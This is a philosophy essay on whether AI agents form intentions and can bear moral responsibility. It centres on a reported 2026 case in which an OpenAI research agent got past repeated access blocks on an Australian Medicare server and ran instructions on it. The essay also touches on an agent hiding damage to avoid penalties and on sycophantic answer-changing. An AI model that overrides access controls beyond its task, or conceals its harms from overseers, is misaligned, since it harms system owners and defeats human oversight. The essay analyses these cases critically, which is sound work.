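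Williams doubts that the function of these states is to direct the model's output. Learning to predict text that people have already written doesn't select states for producing new text, though later training that rewards the model's own answers can. He also notes that the same state may be active while the model is still reading a prompt and has no output to direct. This seems less of a problem, since a person's intention to retire at 65 doesn't direct much of what she does on an ordinary day.

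The case for abstraction may be weaker than the table suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are almost unrelated when taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. So a state that makes a model give opposites depends partly on the question's format. They also found other states that represent concepts more stably across formats.

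The biggest difficulty is commitment, because an intention is supposed to settle what the agent will do. Haiku represented "habit" as well as "rabbit" before it wrote the second line, and Williams says that all the candidates seemed to influence what followed. The model also produces probabilities, so the same prompt might lead to "rabbit" seven times in ten and to something else the other three.

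An active second option doesn't rule out commitment, since a driver can be committed to the ring road and still stay near the exits in case of a traffic jam. Chance doesn't settle the question either, because always picking the most probable token makes the model predictable but no more committed. Once the model has written "like a starving", "habit" hardly fits, so keeping to the other ending doesn't show that the model intended to. A better test would be to make a slightly more attractive rhyme available halfway through the line, while both endings were still possible, and see whether the model kept to its original choice.

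Williams doubts that the question has a simple yes-or-no answer, and he calls the result "mixed" in his PhilPeople summary. In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, he and five co-authors are more positive. They distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist must have, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

### The same model with another prompt

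An internal state is an intention only if it affects behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether language models have stable dispositions to act, and conclude that the evidence is suggestive but not decisive. They don't think it matters that many models can only produce text, because a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Mei and colleagues found that a version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder tended to offer more as the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more striking. These language models use tools and can break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails.

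They also describe three complications. Users set the agents' goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and several influences shape an agent's behaviour, with no clear order of priority. It matters little who sets the goals, since a driver whose employer sends her to the airport still forms her own intentions, and forgetting an intention doesn't show that it never existed. But the influences are a real problem when they conflict, as the instructions and the useless key did in the maze.

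Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest that each session might involve a separate agent. An agent in a chess session would want to win and have no interest in poetry, while the same model might produce an agent that wants to write a poem in another session. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour.

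Treating each session as a separate agent works well for intentions, because an intention to win a game needn't outlast the game. But it doesn't help if a trivial rewording changes what a model does within a single task. The goal of pleasing the user is too easy to ascribe, since almost any answer might please somebody. Ascribing that goal would be a good explanation only if it led to risky predictions, for example that a model will change a correct answer when the conversation indicates that the user would prefer a false one.

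Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can settle the matter without such tests. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever start from the ordinary observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering a question makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so anything that really answers questions has both. But we would also naturally say that Block's conversation machine answers questions, and it only looks up sentences in a table. The argument works only if we already know that chatbots answer questions in the sense that requires beliefs and intentions.

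### Playing a part

*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, argues that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. A model learns from the writing of many people with different aims, and representing what a character believes and wants helps it predict what that character will say next. A researcher who finds a representation of an intention in a model may therefore have found the character's intention rather than the model's own. When a chatbot states an intention, it may likewise be speaking only for its character, as an actor does when he announces that he will kill the king.

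Shanahan and colleagues describe a guessing game in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user returns to the same point and asks for the solution again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The chatbot was playing the part of someone who had an object in mind from the start, as a person playing honestly would.

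This is a good reason not to take a chatbot's word for what it intends, but it doesn't show that a model playing a part has no intentions. If an actor playing a burglar climbs through a real window and leaves with real silver, he has committed burglary, even though he was in character. Similarly, a model playing a travel assistant may book a real flight. If a lasting representation of the meeting guides its choice of flights and makes it look for a train when the flights are full, that representation functions as an intention, whatever part the model is playing.

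When a model writes a story, it can represent an intention without having it. If it writes about a chemist who plans to poison her husband, its representation of her plan will affect the sentences it writes. But if the model intends anything, it intends to write that she buys the arsenic, not to poison anyone. We could test this by giving the model tools for ordering real chemicals and seeing whether it uses them. A model that confused the chemist's intentions with its own would be dangerous, but its confusion would show that a represented intention can come to guide the model's own actions.

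The comparison with actors also breaks down because an actor has intentions of his own, such as giving a good performance, while a language model may have nothing comparable behind the part it plays. We don't ascribe a murderer's intentions to the actor who plays him because the actor has his own. If a model has no intentions apart from its character's, we lose that reason for refusing to ascribe the character's intentions to it. The part may be enough for intention, even with nobody behind it, if the agent is the running system as its program and current memory organise it, because the part is one of the things that organises the system's behaviour.

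### Keeping to a plan for hours

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete about half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes, and it has risen from minutes to hours. Tasks this long involve many steps that have to fit together.

Completing a long task doesn't show that an agent is committed to a plan. A courier who compares routes at every junction can cross a city without ever settling on one. A coding agent could likewise look at the program after every change and work out afresh what to do next. If its decisions were consistent, it would seem to be following a plan.

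But Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents often write out a list of steps and then follow it. The list becomes part of the text that the model processes later, so it can do what a stored decision does for the courier. It can settle what to build, prompt the model to work out how to build it, and rule out changes that would spoil a later step. If the list does guide the work in these ways, the agent has a state that does most of what Bratman said intentions do, at least until the task is over.

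The list may be the agent's only lasting record of its decision, which weakens the objection that the list is only text and no more an intention than a shopping list is. A shopper usually remembers what she decided. The agent is more like someone with severe memory loss who runs her life from a notebook. A forged entry would mislead her, but that doesn't show that her own entries fail to carry out her intentions.

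It is harder to know whether the list guides the agent. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that made the answer look justified but hadn't led them to it. A written plan could be just as misleading. To find out, researchers could change one step in the list, leave the task and the code alone, and see whether the agent's later work changes to match. They could also let the agent discover a slightly better method halfway through one run and a much better method halfway through another. An agent that is committed to its plan should ignore the small improvement but consider the large one. If it switches for every small improvement, then however long it works, it is making a new choice at each step.

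## Is having intentions enough for moral responsibility?

An AI agent that kept to its plans in this way would plausibly intend what it does, and some of what it does might be harmful. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* records that it got past repeated access blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Officials knew of no personal Medicare information that it had reached. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told the government its model had made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

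If a human researcher had done this, we would ask her to explain herself, and most people would blame her. Blaming the agent seems odd, even to someone convinced that it meant to get in.

### Acting, doing wrong and being to blame

Whether an agent acted, whether what it did was wrong, and whether it is to blame are separate questions. A toddler who pulls a cat's tail to see what will happen is acting, and what she does is wrong, at least in the sense that her parents have good reason to stop her and teach her not to do it. But nobody blames her as they would an adult. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, explains that toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts dogs as agents too, although they can't deliberate about reasons.

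Adults can also escape blame, but usually for other reasons. Suppose a nurse gives a patient an injection that someone has secretly poisoned. She isn't to blame for the death because she had no way of knowing about the poison. She has an excuse for this one act, whereas the toddler is not yet the sort of being we hold responsible. Whether to blame an AI agent depends on the details of each incident if AI agents are like the nurse, but not if they are like the toddler.

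### Morality without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They begin by choosing a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features we use to describe a system. At that level, an agent must be able to do three things:

- respond to a stimulus by changing its state;
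- change its state without a stimulus;
- change the rules by which its state changes.

We then set a moral threshold on the features we observe. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

By Floridi and Sanders's criteria, a courier robot that learned from its trips could qualify as a moral agent. If we describe it by the number of flower beds it crushes and set the threshold at zero, crushing one makes it evil. This is a strange use of the word, since the robot may only have had a bad map. Whether it qualifies also depends on who describes it. Its owner sees its habits change from week to week, but an engineer may see a fixed learning procedure. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* takes the designer's point of view and argues, against Floridi and Sanders, that a program controlled by an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent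 and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders accept that an agent can be the source of good or evil without being responsible for it, because responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, replies that we can't separate the two, because identifying someone as a moral agent means treating her as a proper target of praise or blame. This disagreement is partly about words. A threshold is useful for saying that a machine has done something it shouldn't, but it doesn't help us decide whether to blame the machine.

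Another way to bring machines into morality is to treat them as parts of human actions. Véliz describes programs that recruit students for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by looking for people in the poorest areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. Even if such a program has no intentions of its own, it differs from a landslide because people built it to exploit others and it carries out their purpose. We can criticise the program's design as well as the people who designed and used it. Computers also influence what their users do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which affect what people see by how they order results.

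This approach suits the recruiting programs because they do what their owners want. It fits the Medicare breach less well, because OpenAI gave the agent a research task and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told it to break into a server.

*When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) sets three conditions that such an agent might meet by itself. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. We must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm. And its behaviour must show that it understands its responsibility to others. The Medicare agent may have been autonomous enough, but we can explain what it did by supposing that it wanted figures on medicine spending, without supposing any intention to harm. Whether a machine could understand a responsibility is more controversial.

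### Must a moral agent feel anything?

Himma says that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and must know right from wrong. He thinks this knowledge requires concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and a grasp of basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to deserve it. The agent must also be able to tell which facts make a principle relevant and to apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks that all of these abilities presuppose consciousness, although he doesn't list it among them. In his view, it would be irrational to praise or censure something that could never feel pride or shame.

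Véliz develops the argument with the philosophers' example of a zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and betray friends without feeling anything. Véliz thinks it would not be a moral agent, because a being that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to inflict it. Similarly, a robot that carries a woman's heavy shopping is following an instruction. Her aching arms are not its reason for helping, since it has no idea what aching arms feel like. Its "values" are at most a list of items with numerical weights.

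She adds that instructions are imperfect substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry, but a doctor is right to vaccinate a child even if it makes the child cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the robot will still go wrong in the next case nobody foresaw.

This argument is easy to make against the courier, because its concern for flowers is just the number 8. But we can explain what the courier lacks without mentioning feelings. The courier will drive over a hedgehog asleep on its route, because its penalty covers only flower beds and no explanation could extend it to hedgehogs. Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a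 similar case. The courier can do none of these things. Semler argues that all of them depend on reasoning and that none requires experience.

Semler treats responsiveness to moral reasons the same way. In her example, Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower path and injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick path, and be able to change his route because of it. A being without feelings could do this too, if it knew that people want pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects people. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like.

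Véliz accepts that a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks a moral agent must have some experience of pleasure and pain to build on. Semler doubts that such experience lets us grasp unfamiliar kinds of suffering. A person who has sometimes been sad can't work out from this what depression is like. No one can imagine how an octopus feels when it suffers, yet we understand why it is wrong to hurt one. In both cases we rely on knowing *that* someone is suffering, without knowing how it feels.

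Everyone in these examples feels something, so the examples don't prove that a being with no experience could understand morality. Semler admits that this part of her argument is speculative, because no such being exists yet. Véliz appeals to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy and seem unable to appreciate morality. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality without being moved by it, which would make them bad moral agents. They also have wider problems governing their own behaviour, which might explain their failings.

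Semler's argument about understanding is more convincing than Véliz's. Véliz has a stronger case about caring, since a being could know exactly why an act is wrong and be indifferent to it. But caring is partly a matter of what one does. A person who cares about her neighbours notices when they need help and makes sacrifices to provide it. A machine could be disposed to act in these ways. If caring also requires feeling bad when they suffer, a machine without experiences can't care, and we would need to know why blame should depend on that feeling.

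### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference, argues that language models are not proper subjects of moral responsibility. In outline, his argument is:

1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", the capacity to undertake commitments and answer for them.
2. This requires intrinsic intentionality (another name for original intentionality) and the capacity to recognise one's actions as one's own.
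3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and can't recognise their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. So language models are not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

The title refers to the way a program picks a model's next word. Suppose a server has refused an agent access, and the model gives the next word a 60% chance of being "stop", a 30% chance of being "retry" and a 10% chance of being "bypass". The result depends on the method that its developers use to pick a word:

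| Method | "stop" | "retry" | "bypass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the probabilities as they are | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Lower the "temperature" from 1 to 0.5, which favours likely words | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Draw only from the two likeliest words | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Always take the likeliest word | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the first method, the agent might write "stop" today and "bypass" tomorrow in the same situation. Keshet says that this variation may look like choice but is only randomness, which doesn't make the system the author of what it writes. He is right, just as sending the courier down a random route on one trip in ten gave it no more control. But the last method involves no randomness. To find out whether the model chose anything, we have to know how it arrived at 60, 30 and 10. If it got those numbers by working out what would follow from stopping, retrying and getting around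 the block, it had compared its options before the program drew a word.

Keshet argues that even "reasoning" models don't deliberate. They may write out several lines of thought and select one, but he says they typically select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, and don't recognise reasons *as* reasons. This seems a fair description of a system that produces ten answers and returns the most common one. It is a less fair description of a coding agent that abandons a method because the code failed a test, since the failure is a reason to abandon the method.

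### Would the argument rule out brains?

Step 1 of Keshet's argument is plausible if it is about capacities. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient because she forgot to count the sponges expresses no commitment by forgetting. We blame her anyway, since she is able to take on the commitments of a surgeon and could have been more careful. So a responsible agent must be able to make commitments, but it can be to blame for something that doesn't express one.

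Step 3 is unnecessary. If responsibility requires intrinsic intentionality and self-recognition, and language models have neither, then they aren't responsible, whatever free will may be. This helps Keshet, because he describes free will in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He first calls it a capacity to determine one's actions in a way that can't be reduced to external causes alone. Later he says it consists of acting for reasons and owning one's actions, and doesn't depend on indeterminism.

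Step 2 is ambiguous. Keshet says that a state with intrinsic intentionality doesn't depend on outside interpretation, and also that it "has meaning for the subject". The courier's digit might meet the first condition, since it steers the robot without anyone interpreting it. But having meaning *for* someone sounds more like conscious understanding. If independence from interpreters is enough, language models may well have intrinsic intentionality, and step 4 is in doubt. If Keshet means conscious understanding, he is assuming that responsibility requires consciousness, and he would have to answer arguments like Semler's.

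Some of Keshet's support for step 4 would also rule out people. He says that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully characterises a language model's operation, but Putnam proposed such a probabilistic table for human minds. A neuroscientist might one day describe a judge's brain this way, down to the chance that each nerve cell fires, and the judge would still have weighed the evidence. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, so he can't object to such a description in principle. He has to identify something that brains have and models lack, and he can't do that by citing the probabilistic mapping.

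He does offer other candidates. Following Harnad, he says that models trained only on text cannot connect words with things, and that models which also take in images and sound still rely mainly on text. Even if he is right about training, an agent at work is less cut off from the things its words refer to than this suggests. When the Medicare server refused a request, the refusal was about the server and came from it, and what the agent did next changed the server.

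Keshet also stresses that models learn to predict the next token in human writing and never sample their own output during training, but this is true only of the first stage. Later training often rewards a model's own successful answers, so the results of its earlier outputs also shape its behavior.

Keshet's claim that models can't recognise their actions as their own is harder to assess. An agent may write in its log that its change to a file broke something and that it will now undo the change. He would say that writing this doesn't show that the agent recognises the change as its own. We could test the agent by telling it that another program had made the change. If it keeps track of what it has done, it should correct us, even if the log doesn't record who made each change. Passing this test would not show that the agent accepts that it has to answer for the mistake.

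In an appendix, Keshet replies to four objections. He tells followers of Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs may be useful without being true. Christian List can agree, since he takes the usefulness of such a description only as evidence that it is true. Keshet tells functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs wouldn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about inner organisation, so they can exclude a machine that looks up all its replies in a table.

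Compatibilists, who think free will is compatible with determinism, often say that a free action is one that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that models respond only to statistical correlations. We can test that claim by experiment. Semler describes someone who has to divide money between two people and would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other. Researchers could vary facts like this in situations unlike any in an agent's training and see whether its actions change as well as its words.

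The last objection is that models can reason about ethics. Keshet answers that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then in another justify breaking a promise, and be unable to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, so the contradiction alone doesn't disqualify a model from moral responsibility. A more revealing test would be to show the model both statements, ask which it stands by, then give it a promise to keep and see whether it does.

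Keshet therefore hasn't shown that a language model couldn't be responsible. But his demand for commitment is reasonable, and commitment involves more than sticking to a plan. Someone who makes a promise becomes more likely to do as she said, and she also gives another person the right to complain if she doesn't. There is little evidence so far that any model understands its own commitments in this way.

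### Free will without responsibility

List's test for free will is more permissive, requiring only intentional agency, alternatives and causal control. List thinks that great apes plausibly qualify, and he doesn't require consciousness, so even a zombie could have free will. These beings needn't be morally responsible, though, because he treats free will as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. A responsible agent also needs the capacity for moral thinking, which animals largely lack.

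List and Keshet could therefore agree that an AI agent isn't responsible for what it did, while disagreeing about whether it chose to do it. List's account is more helpful because it covers what the agent would need, besides choice, to be responsible. Language models can discuss right and wrong at length, but we don't know how far those discussions govern what they do. The blocks on the Medicare server were signs that someone didn't want outsiders there. A morally competent agent would have treated them as a reason to stop, but this one apparently treated them as obstacles. It may have been unable, like a toddler, to see them as a reason to stop, or it may have been able to and failed.

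List compares AI systems with companies, citing Kendy Hess's argument that companies respond to reasons of their own, act freely and are morally responsible. A company has no experiences as a company, so it might seem to be a moral agent without consciousness. But Semler points out that companies contain conscious people, who may make the company capable of moral agency. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a machine with no conscious parts could be responsible.

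Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that machines may choose their actions but aren't responsible for them, because designers determined the beliefs and desires behind their choices. People don't choose their upbringing either, and Sebo warned at the symposium reported by Facal against holding AI to stricter standards than humans. However, a company has far more control over a model than parents have over a child, and it develops the model as a commercial product. Courtenage's argument is strongest for a machine that does just what its designers wanted, such as the program that finds vulnerable students. It is weaker for the Medicare agent, whose training seems to have produced behaviour that its designers didn't want.

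### What blame is for

People can blame someone to express an attitude, to demand an answer or to discourage them from repeating the act. Blaming a machine may serve some of these purposes but not others.

The attitude involved in blame is usually resentment or indignation. P. F. Strawson distinguished the participant stance, in which we treat others as answerable to us, from the objective stance, in which we treat them as things to be managed. Resentment belongs to the participant stance and is a response to ill will or indifference. Véliz quotes Nomy Arpaly's view that a lack of good will is insufficient responsiveness to moral reasons. If that is right, resentment could be appropriate towards a machine that was able to respond to moral reasons and didn't. But people who express resentment generally want it to hurt, and a machine without feelings can't be hurt. Semler similarly concedes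 that if the point of praising someone is to make her happy, there is no point in praising an agent that can't be happy, although what it did may still deserve praise. Himma's remark about pride and shame supports this limited conclusion, but not his stronger claim that a being without feelings could not be accountable at all.

Alexis Morin-Martel raised a different concern at the symposium. As AI systems become harder to tell from people, we may start to suspect that whoever we are talking to isn't a real agent. We might then stop treating some people as answerable to us.

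People who are blamed are also expected to answer for what they did. A woman who has wronged a friend can explain why she did it, apologise, make amends and behave better in future. A language model can easily produce an explanation and an apology, though the explanation may not give its real reasons. It usually owns nothing it could use to make amends. Many agents would also struggle to behave better, because they start each session with no memory of the last. If the agent is the running system, the one that broke into the Medicare server in June may have stopped running long before anyone could complain to it. Another copy of the model could say sorry, but it would be apologising for something it hadn't done. Engineers can retrain the model so that future copies behave better, but then the engineers are putting things right, not the model.

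Deterrence requires much less. The courier has no feelings, but a high enough penalty for damage keeps it off the flower bed. Suppose its owner imposes the penalty of 8 only when someone notices the damage, which happens half the time. The courier then loses an average of 4 points for the damage. Route A is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points, more than the 5 points for route B, so the courier crushes the flowers. To deter it, someone must notice the damage more than 62.5% of the time. A cleverer courier would also have a reason to hide the damage.

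Dogs and toddlers respond to penalties too, so being able to deter an agent doesn't mean we can blame it. An engineer who can rewrite a program's values also has little need to threaten it. Véliz says that punishing a robot would be only for show, because locking it in a cell takes away a freedom it doesn't value. Shutting down a dangerous agent makes sense as a way to protect people rather than as a punishment.

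Behdadi and Munthe propose that we ask how far to include machines in practices like these, instead of whether machines are really moral agents. The answer can differ between practices. Investigators could reasonably require an agent to account for its actions, and check its account against the record, without anyone resenting the agent or pretending to punish it.

### Who answers for the Medicare breach?

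If an artificial agent isn't to blame for the harm it causes, perhaps nobody is. This worry is called the responsibility gap, after a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn. The argument is roughly that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and the makers of a learning machine can't foresee everything it will learn to do, so they aren't responsible for some of the harm it does.

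But people don't have to foresee the details of a harm to be responsible for it. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he knows it may bite someone. Similarly, a company that gives a persistent agent a goal and access to the internet can foresee that it may try to get past barriers, even if nobody knows about the flaw in a particular server. Véliz says people are responsible for the tools they create and manage. Keshet likewise leaves responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions behind a model.

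In the Medicare case, much of the criticism concerned what people did afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing its agents' past activity. It began this review after another of its agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, an incident that the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* describes. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. It has said that it wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

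Australian officials were slow too. Services Australia, the agency that received the email, read it the next day but did not tell the country's signals intelligence agency until 15 September or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). We can judge all these delays without a theory of machine agency.

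A small gap in responsibility may remain. If a company tested its agent thoroughly, restricted its access and monitored it closely, and the agent still did damage in a way that no reasonable person would have expected, there might be nobody to blame. That is also true of many accidents that don't involve AI, and their victims can receive compensation even if nobody did anything wrong.

Véliz fears that if we blame algorithms, the people behind them will escape blame and become more reckless. But blaming one agent doesn't require us to blame another less. If an officer orders a soldier to burn down a village, we can blame each of them fully. So saying that an AI agent intended to break into a server doesn't make its developers any less responsible. Véliz is probably right, though, that some companies would use the agent's intention as an excuse.

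The law can often avoid the question of what a machine intended. To decide whether a company should pay for harm, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care in testing its agent, limiting its access and warning the people affected. Legislators can also make a company liable whether or not it was careless, or bar it from arguing in its defence that the machine acted on its own. The question is harder to avoid in criminal law, because many offences require someone to have known or intended something, and in a case like this perhaps no human did at the time. Prosecutors would have to look for that state of mind among the staff, and could ask, for example, whether anyone knew that the agents tended to get around access blocks and let them run anyway.

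The agent's intentions still matter for preventing another breach. If it entered the server only to get figures on medicine spending, it might have stayed out had the figures been easy to find elsewhere. It also matters whether it took the blocks for technical faults or recognised them as refusals. Investigators could run the agent against a copy of the server, first with the original blocks and then with a clear notice that outsiders may not enter. If the notice stops it, the agent probably misunderstood the blocks, and clearer warnings would help. If it reads the notice and goes in anyway, its developers need to change what it will do to finish a task.
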